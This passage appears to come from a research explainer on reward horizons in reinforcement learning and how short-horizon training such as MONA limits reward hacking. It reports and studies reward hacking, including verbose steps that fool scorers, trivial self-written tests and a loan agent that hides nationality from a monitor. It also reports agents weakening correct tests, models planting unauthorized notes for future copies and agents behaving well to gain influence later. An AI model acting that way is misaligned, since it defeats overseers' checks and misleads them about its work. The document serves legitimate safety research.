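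*Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reverses the gate for software agents, so that step rewards count only when the long-term reward passes a threshold. This stops an agent from collecting step rewards without doing the job, but an agent that fakes the outcome can still collect them.

| Scheme | Early hack that the overseer notices | Early hack that the overseer misses | Useful-looking steps that don't finish the task |
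| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum, full-episode credit | Rewarded if the gain is large enough | Rewarded | Rewarded if $w$ is low enough |
| Outcome reaches only the last steps | Discouraged | Neither rewarded nor discouraged | Rewarded in the early steps |
| Outcome counts only if every step passes | Discouraged | Rewarded in full | Not rewarded |
| Step scores count only if the outcome is good | Rewarded if the gain is large enough | Rewarded | Not rewarded |

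### Process and outcome feedback on math problems

Most published experiments with these combinations use tasks whose outcomes are fairly easy to check, such as math problems with known answers. The step scores are then easier to exploit than the outcomes, and most of the hacks researchers report exploit those scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards can outperform process reward models in reinforcement learning, partly because noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking. MONA is meant for the opposite situation, where the outcome reward can't be trusted.

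In an early comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) tested the two kinds of feedback separately, training a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems. Training on final answers alone gave about the same rate of wrong answers as imitating human solutions (23.5% against 22.3%), but more of its right answers contained a mistake in the reasoning. When a reward model chose among 96 solutions to each problem, the share of right answers with such a mistake was 12.4%, compared with 4.4% for imitation.

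One of their methods was close to MONA with M = 1. It treated each step as a separate episode, generated 96 candidates for it, and kept the one that a reward model trained on human step labels rated highest. The resulting model got 12.9% of answers wrong, and 3.8% of its right answers contained a mistake. A similar method that chose whole solutions, using a reward model trained on final answers, reached 12.7% and 3.4%. So the short horizon cost almost nothing here. (The step-level reward model had started as a copy of the outcome-trained one, so it wasn't wholly independent of outcomes.)

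Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason why the two gave such similar results. The reward model trained on final answers agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. It had apparently learned to check the reasoning because that was easier than working out the answer. The team warned that this might not hold outside math. Bad steps in math usually lead to a wrong answer, but manipulating a user, for instance, may raise the satisfaction that the user reports.

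Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested both a weighted sum and a gate. They trained small models (100 million parameters) on synthetic arithmetic problems where a program could check every step. Adding step checks to the outcome reward raised first-attempt accuracy by 4–5% on problems longer than any in training. An answer counted as correct only if its reasoning was also correct. Among the weighted sums, 0.2 on the outcome and 0.8 on the steps gave the best balance, and the gate did better still.

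The threshold helps explain why a low outcome weight worked. The step score was the share of correct steps. A shortcut that turned a wrong answer into a right one gained 0.2 in reward and lost 0.8 times the share of steps it made incorrect, so it raised the total reward only if that share was less than a quarter. This setup is close to the best case for a gate, because the checker could compare every step with a known solution.

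Learned step scores are less reliable. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that outcome rewards can reinforce flawed reasoning. The language model Claude judged the reasoning to be flawed in 26% of the correct answers they sampled from a 7-billion-parameter math model. But when they added the average step score to the outcome reward with a weight of 0.8, the model hacked the reward by writing verbose, repetitive steps.

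Their alternative uses step scores only to choose which attempts to train on. The model generates more attempts than training will use. The method keeps the correct attempts with the best step scores and, in one version, the incorrect attempts with the worst scores, then applies the ordinary outcome reward. In their sample, this removed about 66% of the correct answers with flawed reasoning. The method improved both accuracy and reasoning more than strong alternatives did. A flawed attempt that the step scorer rates too highly can still enter the training set, but its step score no longer increases its reward.

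### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

The way training combines step scores can matter as much as their weight. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame much of the hacking of process reward models on the standard practice of adding up later scores. They propose crediting a step with the lowest score from that step onward:

$$G_t = \min(r_t, r_{t+1}, \dots, r_n).$$

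Suppose a solution has three steps of general thinking that score 1 each, followed by a wrong calculation that scores −0.5. Adding up the scores from each step onward gives returns of 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so training reinforces the thinking even though the solution failed. Taking the minimum instead gives all four steps −0.5, and any steps after the worst one would get no credit or blame. Another thinking step would add 1 to the sum but could not raise the minimum.

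Cheng and colleagues saw this hack in practice when their model learned to think about problems without solving them. With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model averaged about 30% on five math benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Adding rewards for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. With the minimum score instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates.

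| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average on five benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| No further training | 39.5% |
| Final answers only | 48.3% |
| Lowest step score only | 49.3% |
| Lowest step score, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Nearly all of the combination's lead in this table comes from one benchmark. On the other four, the three training methods average within a point of each other. But the combination also came first with two other base models, by 2 to 3 points.

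Using the minimum step score delayed hacking but did not end it. When the model trained on step scores alone, it began hacking at about update 270, answering with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model rated these answers highly because its score for each step did not depend on whether more steps followed. The minimum does nothing to discourage such answers, since adding a step can never raise it. *PRPO* (2026) raises a different objection, that the minimum discards information about the other steps, especially the good ones. Its method keeps all the step scores and shifts them according to the final outcome.

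Rewarding some final answers stabilized the training. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a run with another model, that model began producing long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted and the step scorer didn't flag, and training collapsed within five updates. They tried giving no reward to solutions that a repetition detector caught, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

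Taking the minimum doesn't shorten the horizon, because a low score at step 30 still reduces the credit for step 1. A multi-step hack also keeps a high minimum if all its steps look good. Setting M = 1 might not have prevented the endless thinking either, because another thinking step can score better than a risky attempt at the solution.

### Combined rewards in longer agent tasks

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested a combination on agents that edit movie trailers. One language model scored each turn after seeing the response from the agent's tools. The outcome score came from automatic checks, a different language model, or both, depending on the task. The advantage for turn $t$ of attempt $i$ was

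$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}},$$

where λ is the weight on the turn score (unrelated to the λ in advantage estimation). Every turn got credit for the final outcome but only for its own turn score, so the two parts had different horizons.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Score on all tasks | Score on the longest tasks | Runs stopped by a limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
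| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Outcome plus turn scores, λ = 0.5 | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Same, with λ lowered to zero midway | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

With λ fixed at 0.5, the agent averaged 166 tool calls per run, compared with 52 after outcome-only training. It kept gathering evidence and often delivered no result. Late in training, its turn scores rose while its outcome scores fell. This resembles the case of the overseer who always thinks one more revision would help. The one-step horizon on the turn scores couldn't prevent it, because each call could look useful by itself.

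The turn scores still helped on the longest tasks, which involved adding sound and transitions. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because good and bad turns were more mixed there. Their scorer rated 36% of the untrained model's turns on these tasks as bad, compared with 9% to 12% on the others. A single outcome score gives the good and bad turns in an attempt the same credit.

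## Can training reward long-range influence even when each episode is scored alone?

Training can reward long-range influence even when each episode is scored alone, if the results of one episode can affect later ones by another route. Scoring each episode alone only means that the update for an action ignores what happens in later episodes. Developers also choose between trained agents, reuse environments and memory, and train new models on the output of old ones, and each of these can favor an agent whose behavior brings benefits later. Researchers have shown the effect in very small experiments, but in language models they have mostly shown that these channels between episodes exist. There is much less evidence that training rewards a language model for exploiting them when the developers didn't intend it.

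*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) illustrates the puzzle with an agent that each day can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. An agent that always gives earns 10 points a day, and one that always takes earns 1. Carlsmith calls the day the "intuitive episode" because it is the unit the designers have in mind. The "incentivized episode" is the period over which training actually pushes the agent to care about consequences, and it may be longer than a day.

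A basic policy-gradient algorithm, which makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it, should teach this agent to take. After a day of giving, taking earns 11 points and giving earns 10. After a day of taking, taking earns 1 and giving earns 0. Taking is one point better either way, and the 10 points inherited from the previous day cancel out because they don't depend on today's action. But a procedure that ranks whole agents by their daily scores would put an agent that gives every day far above one that takes every day.

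### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this directly in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by getting better at predicting, as its designers intended, or by driving away the users who are hard to predict.

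In their test, an agent repeatedly cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on its present action and its previous one:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The discount factor γ is 0, so a properly myopic agent should defect, and an agent that mostly cooperates fails the test. Agents trained with plain policy gradients passed the test.

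The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once. After every interval of T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's score was only its reward at the last step of the interval, and each still trained with γ = 0. With large populations (they tried up to 1,000) and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate.

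This happened even at T = 1, when selection used a single reward. In an example adapted from the paper's appendix, five learners all cooperate and earn 0 until one switches to defection and earns 0.5. The procedure copies it over one of the others. At the next step, the original defector earns −0.5, the lowest reward, while its copy earns 0.5, so the procedure copies the copy over the original, which was already defecting. One step later, both earn −0.5, and cooperators start to replace them. A learner that earns a high reward now probably cooperated at the previous step, so selecting on present reward also selects for past cooperation.

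Selection over a longer period was also enough by itself to make agents cooperate. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second policy-gradient algorithm that maximized total reward over the last T steps, agents cooperated only if T was greater than 1.

Q-learning, which here keeps a running average of the reward for each action, could fail even without an outer procedure. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time. Its average for cooperation stayed near zero because it had usually cooperated the step before. Trying defection earned 0.5 once, but continuing to defect earned −0.5 each time and pulled the average for defection back down. Both averages were around −0.07. The agent always learned to defect unless the researchers started it in a cooperative state with one made-up memory of a bad defection, so the experiment shows that the failure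 is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

### Swapping environments between learners

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, switching after every step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to the next learner to use that copy. Under population-based training, the next learner is a competitor, so cooperating no longer improves a learner's rank. The remedy works fully only if there are more copies than steps between selections, so that no learner revisits a copy before the next selection.

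Swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of plain training, except when populations were small and selection was frequent. With ten learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. None of the Q-learning runs with swapping settled into cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, simulating a news site where showing an article increases users' interest in its topic and changes which users come back. Population-based training with 20 learners and 10-step intervals made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests shift faster and further. Once accuracy passed 60%, it caused more shift than plain training at the same accuracy. Swapping had no clear effect on the shift. The researchers think it is unsuitable here because each copy of the site develops a different audience, so a learner moved to another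 copy meets users who need different recommendations. A long-running software project would probably have the same problem, since an agent can't usefully swap places with one working on a very different codebase.

### Choosing agents by long-run results

A developer who trains with M = 1 still chooses which checkpoint (saved version of the model) to keep and which settings to use next time. If the developer bases those choices on results at the end of long tasks, the selection has a long horizon even though the training doesn't.

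Suppose two checkpoints of the agent that writes tests and then code earn equal step scores, but one happens to prefer trivial tests. A developer who keeps the checkpoint whose programs pass more of their own tests will keep this hack. Choosing by step scores alone would restore the short horizon. Held-out tests would be safer than the agent's own because the agent can't influence them, but choosing by them would still select on outcomes.

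*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) argues that discussions of AI motives have paid too little attention to this kind of choice. Developers inspect a model before release and retrain it if they dislike what they find. Ideally this removes bad behavior, but it could also favor a model that behaves well in order to be released and gain influence later. The essay adds that process-based supervision, the family of methods that includes MONA, doesn't make such a model less likely to survive training, because such a model would also aim for high step scores. Both claims rest on reasoning about incentives, without experiments.

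Carlsmith replies that outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, depending on the details. A rough calculation supports this. Picking the best of 16 checkpoints conveys at most four bits of information about long-run results (log₂ 16), while gradient descent may adjust every parameter thousands of times. The test by Krueger and colleagues also made selection unusually easy. Their policy had a single parameter, and about half the learners would have started out leaning toward cooperation, so the outer loop only had to preserve that leaning. A complicated scheme spanning many episodes would have to appear in one of the candidates before anyone could select it. But four bits are enough if the candidates already differ in some simple tendency, such as how easy they make their tests.

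A contributor to the online discussion *How do you even tell that an algorithm is optimizing something?* says that most training algorithms in use converge, at least roughly, on maximizing reward per episode, and that in most cases they clearly don't optimize across the boundary between episodes.

### Value estimates that cross the boundary

Training can reward influence beyond an episode when an algorithm bootstraps from a learned value function and the code doesn't mark where episodes end. After an episode's last step, the value of the next state should be zero. If the ending isn't marked, the algorithm instead counts the predicted value of the next episode's first state toward the last action. This is harmless if the environment resets to a fresh state that the agent can't influence. But if the agent's files persist, training can reinforce leaving them in a condition that makes the next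 task easier to score well on, and the value function then spreads this credit back to earlier steps. A designer can prevent this by setting the next value to zero at every episode boundary.

Some researchers carry rewards across episodes on purpose. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a 4-billion-parameter model up to three attempts at each task. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a reflection for its next one. The return for an action in attempt $n$ was

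$$G^{(n)}_t = g^{(n)}_t + \sum_{m>n} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g^{(m)}_0,$$

where $g$ is the ordinary return within one attempt and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, usually 0.6, discounts later attempts. The researchers compared this with GiGPO, which credits each attempt only with its own result.

| Task | GiGPO, first attempt | GiGPO, within three | Cross-episode, first attempt | Cross-episode, within three |
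| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Online shopping | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

On two of the three tasks, the model did worse on its first attempt and much better by its third. This fits a model that has learned to use an early attempt to gather information, and its attempts were also more varied. Adding reflections to the record of earlier attempts raised the final Sokoban score from 34.8% to 55.9%. So even a small language model can learn to give up some early success and write notes that help later attempts, if training credits it for doing so. The designers wanted this behavior. To return to a one-attempt horizon, they would have to set $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ to zero and also stop rewarding each reflection with the result of the next attempt.

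Cross-episode rewards can have the side effect of encouraging an agent to delay scoring. *MAGE* (2026) rewards each episode for its improvement over the one before, so a point scored in the second of three episodes lowers the reward for the third by one. With a cross-episode discount of 0.6 and no discount within episodes, that point is worth only 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 to the agent, while a point in the third is worth 0.6. The agent would therefore gain by saving a point for the last episode if it could.

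### Memory, files and shared workspaces

Many language-model agents keep notes between sessions, and these notes can change their behavior without any update to the model's weights (its learned parameters). *The Memory Trap* (Liang and Fernández Fisac, 2026) compared six frontier models with and without notes from earlier sessions. Agents given notes from sessions in which they had legitimately repaired outdated tests later weakened correct tests that had caught broken safeguards. The notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a coding benchmark, and the increase was larger for the stronger models in Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus series.

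*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a similar effect as "deployment-time reward hacking". Its experiments gave agents records of past actions in areas such as sales and medicine, along with the feedback those actions received. The agents could learn simple rules that correlated with high ratings, even when the rules served the user badly. Without this memory, every model had an unsafe rate of zero.

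Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that a goal given to an agent in its instructions could pass through memory to later agents that had no such instructions. When the memory tool was unavailable, the goal sometimes passed through ordinary files.

All of these experiments held the weights fixed, so they show carry-over between sessions but not that training rewards it. An incident at OpenAI comes closer to showing that. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, during reinforcement learning, some of the company's models wrote unauthorized instructions into the summaries that let them continue a long task after a context reset. OpenAI found 27 such summaries in one training run, and at least one of the instructions affected later behavior. This influence extends past the training horizon only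 if the developer scores each stretch between resets as its own episode, rather than treating the whole task as one. The report also doesn't establish that reward caused the models to write the instructions.

Plain policy gradients wouldn't normally reinforce a note that helps only later episodes, for the same reason they taught the agent in the prisoner's dilemma to defect. But selection can still act on the notes themselves. If an agent's memory keeps notes from successful sessions and deletes the rest, the surviving notes are those that correlate with success, whatever the reason. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares this to cultural evolution and calls current discussion of it quite speculative.

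Shared files can also distort algorithms that compare attempts. Suppose GRPO compares eight attempts at a task that all use the same folder. If four succeed, each success has an advantage of +1. If one attempt succeeds and then damages the folder so that the other seven fail, its advantage rises to about +2.6, though its own reward hasn't changed. GRPO would reinforce the damage. An attempt that left a helpful note for the others would lower its own advantage, much as swapping makes cooperation help a competitor. This follows from the formula, but it applies only if the attempts can affect one another.

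To isolate episodes, a developer would have to give each attempt its own copy of the environment, including caches and any outside services the agent can write to, and delete that copy afterwards. Agents that need memory could start from a fixed set of notes that no training episode can change. Isolating episodes is harder than it sounds. Das and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents in separate cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI turned an internal package registry into a message board, where later agents read and built on earlier agents' notes.

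### Training on the output of earlier versions

The output of one model often becomes training data for the next. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, show that this can amount to reinforcement learning even when nobody defines a reward. Suppose people keep a model's good answers and discard the rest. Give each kept answer $y$ a reward $R(y)$ of 1 and each discarded answer 0. The policy-gradient update for a question $x$ is

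$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

so the discarded answers drop out, and what remains points in the same direction as ordinary training to imitate the kept ones. Answers from older versions need an additional weight, because the current model would produce them with different probabilities.

The researchers repeated this cycle for five generations with a 4-billion-parameter model, keeping only correct solutions to planning puzzles and preferring the shortest. The number of solved puzzles roughly tripled in two domains and rose fivefold in a third. Most of the first model's block-stacking plans had 20 steps or fewer, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35.

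A program checked these solutions immediately, so the experiment didn't test influence over long periods. Outside the laboratory, the check can come much later. If people publish code only after it has worked for six months, and a company trains its next model on published code, then those six months of results help determine which behavior the next model learns. This would be true even if the company scored every reply myopically in its own training. Corrêa and colleagues warn that such an implicit reward is hard to control and could conflict with safety training.

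Reusing a model's output without selecting for success seems to have a much weaker effect. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then trained each generation on text from the previous one. In most runs the trait stayed level or faded. With synthetic documents as training data, it grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, their threshold for growth, in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth was also sensitive to small changes in the setup. One trait grew with 24 starting examples but faded almost to nothing with 26.

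Traits grew reliably when each round trained the latest model to prefer its own recent answers over those of the original model. That setup builds in a preference for newer answers, which real users may not share. When every round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly stopped. Restarting can therefore weaken this effect, although selected data can still carry information forward. To restore the intended horizon, a developer would also have to select data using judgements made before the data's long-run effects were known.

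### A drawback of perfect isolation

Isolating episodes from one another removes the reward for influencing later ones, but it may also remove a penalty for wanting to. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, a 2026 essay, considers a model that already wants high reward for its future copies as well as itself. If episodes interact, this model will sometimes sacrifice its own score to help another copy, and training will discourage that. If episodes are completely separate, it has no chance to make that sacrifice, so training doesn't discourage the motive and it may survive. The essay tentatively gives a 55% chance that a reward-seeking model in the near future would care only about its current episode, and a 45% chance that it would care about later ones too.

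Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that a model's motives could also become longer-term after training, as copies of the model share context and notes. Both claims are arguments rather than findings. If they are right, a developer who isolates training episodes would still need to test how the model behaves when it can influence later episodes, and keep testing after deployment.

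## Should the horizon change during training?

Changing the horizon during training can make learning easier, but it doesn't combine the safety of a short horizon with the performance of a long one. Researchers usually start with a short horizon and lengthen it, because agents struggle at first to learn from distant rewards. The agent then ends up with the incentives of the long horizon. Shortening the horizon instead leaves the agent with the safer incentives, and in one small experiment it removed a reward hack the agent had already learned. Whether it would do the same in a large language model depends partly on whether the overseer prefers honest steps to the steps of the hack.

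### Why a long horizon is hard at the start

An untrained agent rarely completes a long task. If it gets each step right 80% of the time and must get every step right, it completes a 5-step task about 33% of the time and a 20-step task about 1% of the time. With a single reward at the end, nearly all attempts at the longer task score zero, so the reward doesn't show which ones came close. Shortening the horizon solves this problem only if someone also scores the steps along the way.

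A long horizon also adds noise. If the later rewards vary independently, the sum of 100 of them is ten times as noisy as a single reward.

A longer horizon can also make value estimates unstable, because bootstrapping passes errors from state to state. If every update target is too high by a small amount $b$, the error settles at $b/(1-\gamma)$, which is $10b$ for γ = 0.9 and $100b$ for γ = 0.99. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports that, for an agent that adjusts another algorithm's settings, larger discount factors helped with long-range planning but made learning less stable.

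### Raising the discount factor in stages

François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried starting with a low γ and raising it as training progressed. Their agent learned Atari games with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from each available action. After every 250,000 steps, they updated the discount factor by the rule

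$$\gamma_{k+1} = 1 - 0.98\,(1-\gamma_k),$$

which lengthens the rule-of-thumb horizon, 1/(1−γ), by about 2% each time. The discount factor reached 0.99 after 20 million steps, so it must have started at about 0.95. The horizon therefore grew from about 20 steps to 100. The comparison runs used γ = 0.99 throughout.

| Game | Fixed γ, 20 million steps | Rising γ, 20 million steps | Fixed γ, 50 million steps | Rising γ, 50 million steps |
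| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seaquest | 4,072 | 6,095 | 6,150 | 6,016 |
| Q*bert | 7,960 | 13,031 | 12,958 | 13,997 |
| Breakout | 363 | 356 | 401 | 389 |
| Enduro | 846 | 996 | 817 | 929 |
| Beam Rider | 8,699 | 9,741 | 9,606 | 10,677 |

The rising discount factor mainly made learning faster. In Q*bert, its lead shrank from 64% after 20 million steps to 8% after 50 million. Final scores improved much more when the researchers also lowered the learning rate over time. When they let the discount factor keep rising past about 0.99, value estimates became far too high and scores dropped sharply.

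Raising γ also carries a risk that the Seaquest average doesn't show. Two of the five runs with a rising γ scored above 11,000 after 20 million steps, but the other three scored about 2,600, less than any run with a fixed γ. François-Lavet and colleagues explain that a low γ reduces exploration, so the agent can get stuck with a mediocre strategy.

*Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (2022) describes a schedule for a robot that pushes and grasps objects. The schedule starts at γ = 0 and reaches its final value after 10,000 iterations, to keep the network's random initial estimates out of early training.

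### From one minute to fourteen in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five learned the team game Dota 2 by playing against itself, and beat the world champions in April 2019. Games last about 45 minutes on average, and the system acted about every 0.133 seconds, so a game took some 20,000 moves. In a blog post, OpenAI (2018) described raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. This small change in γ greatly increased how far ahead the system optimized, measured in playing time.

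| γ | Rule-of-thumb horizon in steps | In playing time | Delay that halves a reward's weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.998 | 500 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds |
| 0.9993 | About 1,350 | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 0.9997 | About 3,300 | 7 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 0.999841 | 6,300 | 14 minutes | 10 minutes |

The last value comes from *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019). According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's full account of the project, the horizon rose from 60 to 840 seconds over the ten months of training. The system sent its experience for training in 34-second pieces, so information about rewards many minutes away had to come through the value function.

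The researchers also took an agent trained with a 3-minute horizon and trained it further with longer ones. Its win rate increased up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller. They started with a skilled agent because they didn't expect a new one to plan far ahead. The experiment shows that a skilled agent can benefit from a longer horizon, but it doesn't show that starting with a long horizon would have failed.

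OpenAI later trained a second agent from scratch, raising its horizon only from 3 minutes to 6. This agent took about a fifth of the computation to train and won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. The researchers concluded that raising OpenAI Five's horizon from 6 minutes to 14 hadn't been important.

### Longer episodes for language models

Recent schedules for language-model agents usually raise the number of turns the agent may take, not the discount factor. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a schedule called ScalingInter-RL, which starts with a low limit on turns and raises it after a set number of training updates. When they trained agents to answer questions with a search engine, a fixed limit of 10 turns worked better at first than a limit of 5, but then performance collapsed. With a limit of 5, training was stable but stopped improving.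 Raising the limit in stages gave the best final results.

They also compared staged and unstaged training on five kinds of task, using a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Task | No training | Training without stages | Training with stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using websites | 9.8 | 22.0 | 26.0 |
| Answering questions by searching | 18.8 | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| Crafting items in a text game | 42.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
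| Following instructions in a grid world | 66.7 | 92.2 | 96.7 |
| Simulated science experiments | 1.5 | 50.5 | 57.0 |

Most of the improvement came from training itself, and the stages added 2 to 6.5 points. The website test had only 50 tasks, so a 4-point gain there means two more tasks completed.

*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) describes a similar method for web agents called TTI, which trains the agent to imitate every action in its successful attempts. With a fixed limit of 5 steps, the agent learned quickly but then got worse, and it often stopped too early even when it had more time. With a limit of 20, it learned slowly. At first it associated actions such as going back or trying random links with success, because in successful attempts they got the same credit as the useful actions.

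TTI instead raises the limit from 10 steps to 20 and then 30 in the first three rounds of training. In a small test, this led to a success rate of 32.3%, compared with 29.5% for a schedule that added one step per round. The slower schedule had reached a limit of only about 20 steps when the test ended after ten rounds, so its lower score may be due to the shorter final limit rather than the slower pace.

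On WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 55.8% before training. Training with TTI raised the score to 64.8%, compared with 59.1% for training with a fixed limit of 10 steps. Training with a fixed limit of 30 steps, which allowed long episodes from the start, lowered the score from 55.8% to 45.2%.

Neither method ever trains with a short optimization horizon in MONA's sense, because both credit the final result to every step of an episode, however long it is. Raising the limit from 10 steps to 30 can spread that credit over more steps, but only because episodes can be longer. A 10-step limit does prevent the agent from completing a hack that needs 11 steps, but it also prevents any honest work that takes that long. A hack that takes 8 steps still earns full reward, whereas training with M = 1 would give its early steps no credit for the payoff.

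The same is true when developers let a reasoning model write longer answers as training progresses, a practice Xi and colleagues compare to their own method. Suppose the limit on an answer rises from 8,000 tokens to 16,000, with one reward at the end. The model can write more, but the horizon still covers the full episode, whether a step is a token or the whole answer, so the share of the episode that gets credit doesn't change.

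An agent that learns to use many turns may not be better at each turn. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared trained and untrained models under different limits on turns. The trained models' advantage grew with the limit. At low limits, the untrained model did better on some tasks, even though both models could still have scored much higher within the limit.

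### What an early short phase leaves behind

In the earlier grid-world example, the agent can push one box into the hole honestly or block the camera and push in two. If the designers train with M = 6 and then switch to M = 11, the agent first learns the honest route because it scores higher. After the switch, the honest route is worth 0.96 and the hack 1.89, the same as if M had been 11 from the start. Training now favors the hack whenever the agent tries it.

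The first phase can still affect how often the agent tries it. In basic policy-gradient training, when an agent chooses between two routes and takes the hack with probability $p$, the average push toward the hack is proportional to

$$p\,(1-p)\times(\text{the hack's return} - \text{the honest return}).$$

If the agent starts the second phase with $p$ = 0.001 instead of 0.5, this push is initially about 250 times weaker, so a short run might end before the agent learns the hack. But the first phase only delays the hack, because the push grows as $p$ rises, and in a long enough run the agent can come to use the hack most of the time.

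A model's existing habits can have the same effect. In early versions of the coding exercise with self-written tests, the language model almost never tried to hack, and both ordinary training and MONA produced honest agents. But this protection depends on luck and on the length of training, because ordinary training still rewards the hack if the agent finds it.

An early phase may also make a hack easier to find. An agent that has learned to push boxes accurately needs fewer lucky moves to block the camera than one that moves at random. If the early phase rewards a short hack, the agent may carry that habit into the long phase.

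With discounting, even the early phase may not be safe. In the grid world, the hack has the higher discounted return once γ exceeds about 0.863, so a schedule that starts at 0.95, as in the Atari experiments, would favor it from the beginning. A schedule that started at 0.8 and followed the same rule would cross the threshold after 19 increases. The designers might not notice the problem from the training scores, because the measured reward goes up when the agent switches to the hack.

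### Training on outcomes first

In the reverse order, an agent would first learn from outcomes and then be trained with M = 1. It would finish training under MONA's incentives, but it would start the second phase with whatever it had learned in the first, including any hacks.

The Camera Dropbox experiment tests this second phase, because Farquhar and colleagues used MONA to retrain a small network that always hacked. The network unlearned the hack about as quickly as a new one learned the intended behavior. The approval signal was exact and came from the value function of an honest policy. The published curve shows the best of three trials, judged by the reward the agent could observe, but the other two looked similar.

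The change probably began with the moves that block the camera. Pushing in the second box still earns a point immediately, so even M = 1 rewards that last move. But the blocking moves no longer get credit for that point, and they score slightly worse than moves toward the hole because the honest policy would need longer to finish after them. The agent can learn this by trying a single different move, without finding a complete honest route, because training scores each move separately.

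This explanation depends on approval that favors the honest move. M = 1 removes the reward for setting up a hack but doesn't penalize it. In the loan task, the agent with ordinary training learned to hide an applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, and the monitor almost never objected. If this agent were switched to M = 1 with the same monitor, slanted and neutral summaries would score about the same, so training wouldn't push the agent back toward neutral ones. It would also still earn immediate reward for decisions that read the slant correctly. The hack could therefore survive the switch, although MONA avoided it when training started from a model that hadn't learned it. An overseer who could recognize and prefer neutral summaries would fix this, but MONA is used because overseers may miss such things.

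A long first phase can also teach good strategies that nobody would have thought to approve. The second phase would keep them only if their steps score at least as well as the alternatives, so an overseer who doesn't see their value could train them away along with the hacks.

The grid-world result leaves several other questions open for large models. The small network acted in one tiny environment, so training could revisit nearly every situation where it might hack. A language model works on far more varied tasks, and might stop hacking on those used in the second phase but continue on others. It might also have practiced making its steps look good to an overseer, which was impossible in the grid world because approval there was exact. The experiment tracked behavior during MONA training, so it doesn't show whether the network had lost the hack or would quickly return to it if ordinary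 training resumed.

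## Can useful work and reward hacking be separated by horizon?

Useful work and reward hacking can be separated if the task needs a shorter horizon than the shortest hack does. Let $H$ be the sufficient horizon, meaning the shortest optimization horizon at which training produces an agent that does the job, given the approval available. Let $L$ be the setup length of the shortest hack. A safe and useful setting then has to satisfy

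$$H \le M < L,$$

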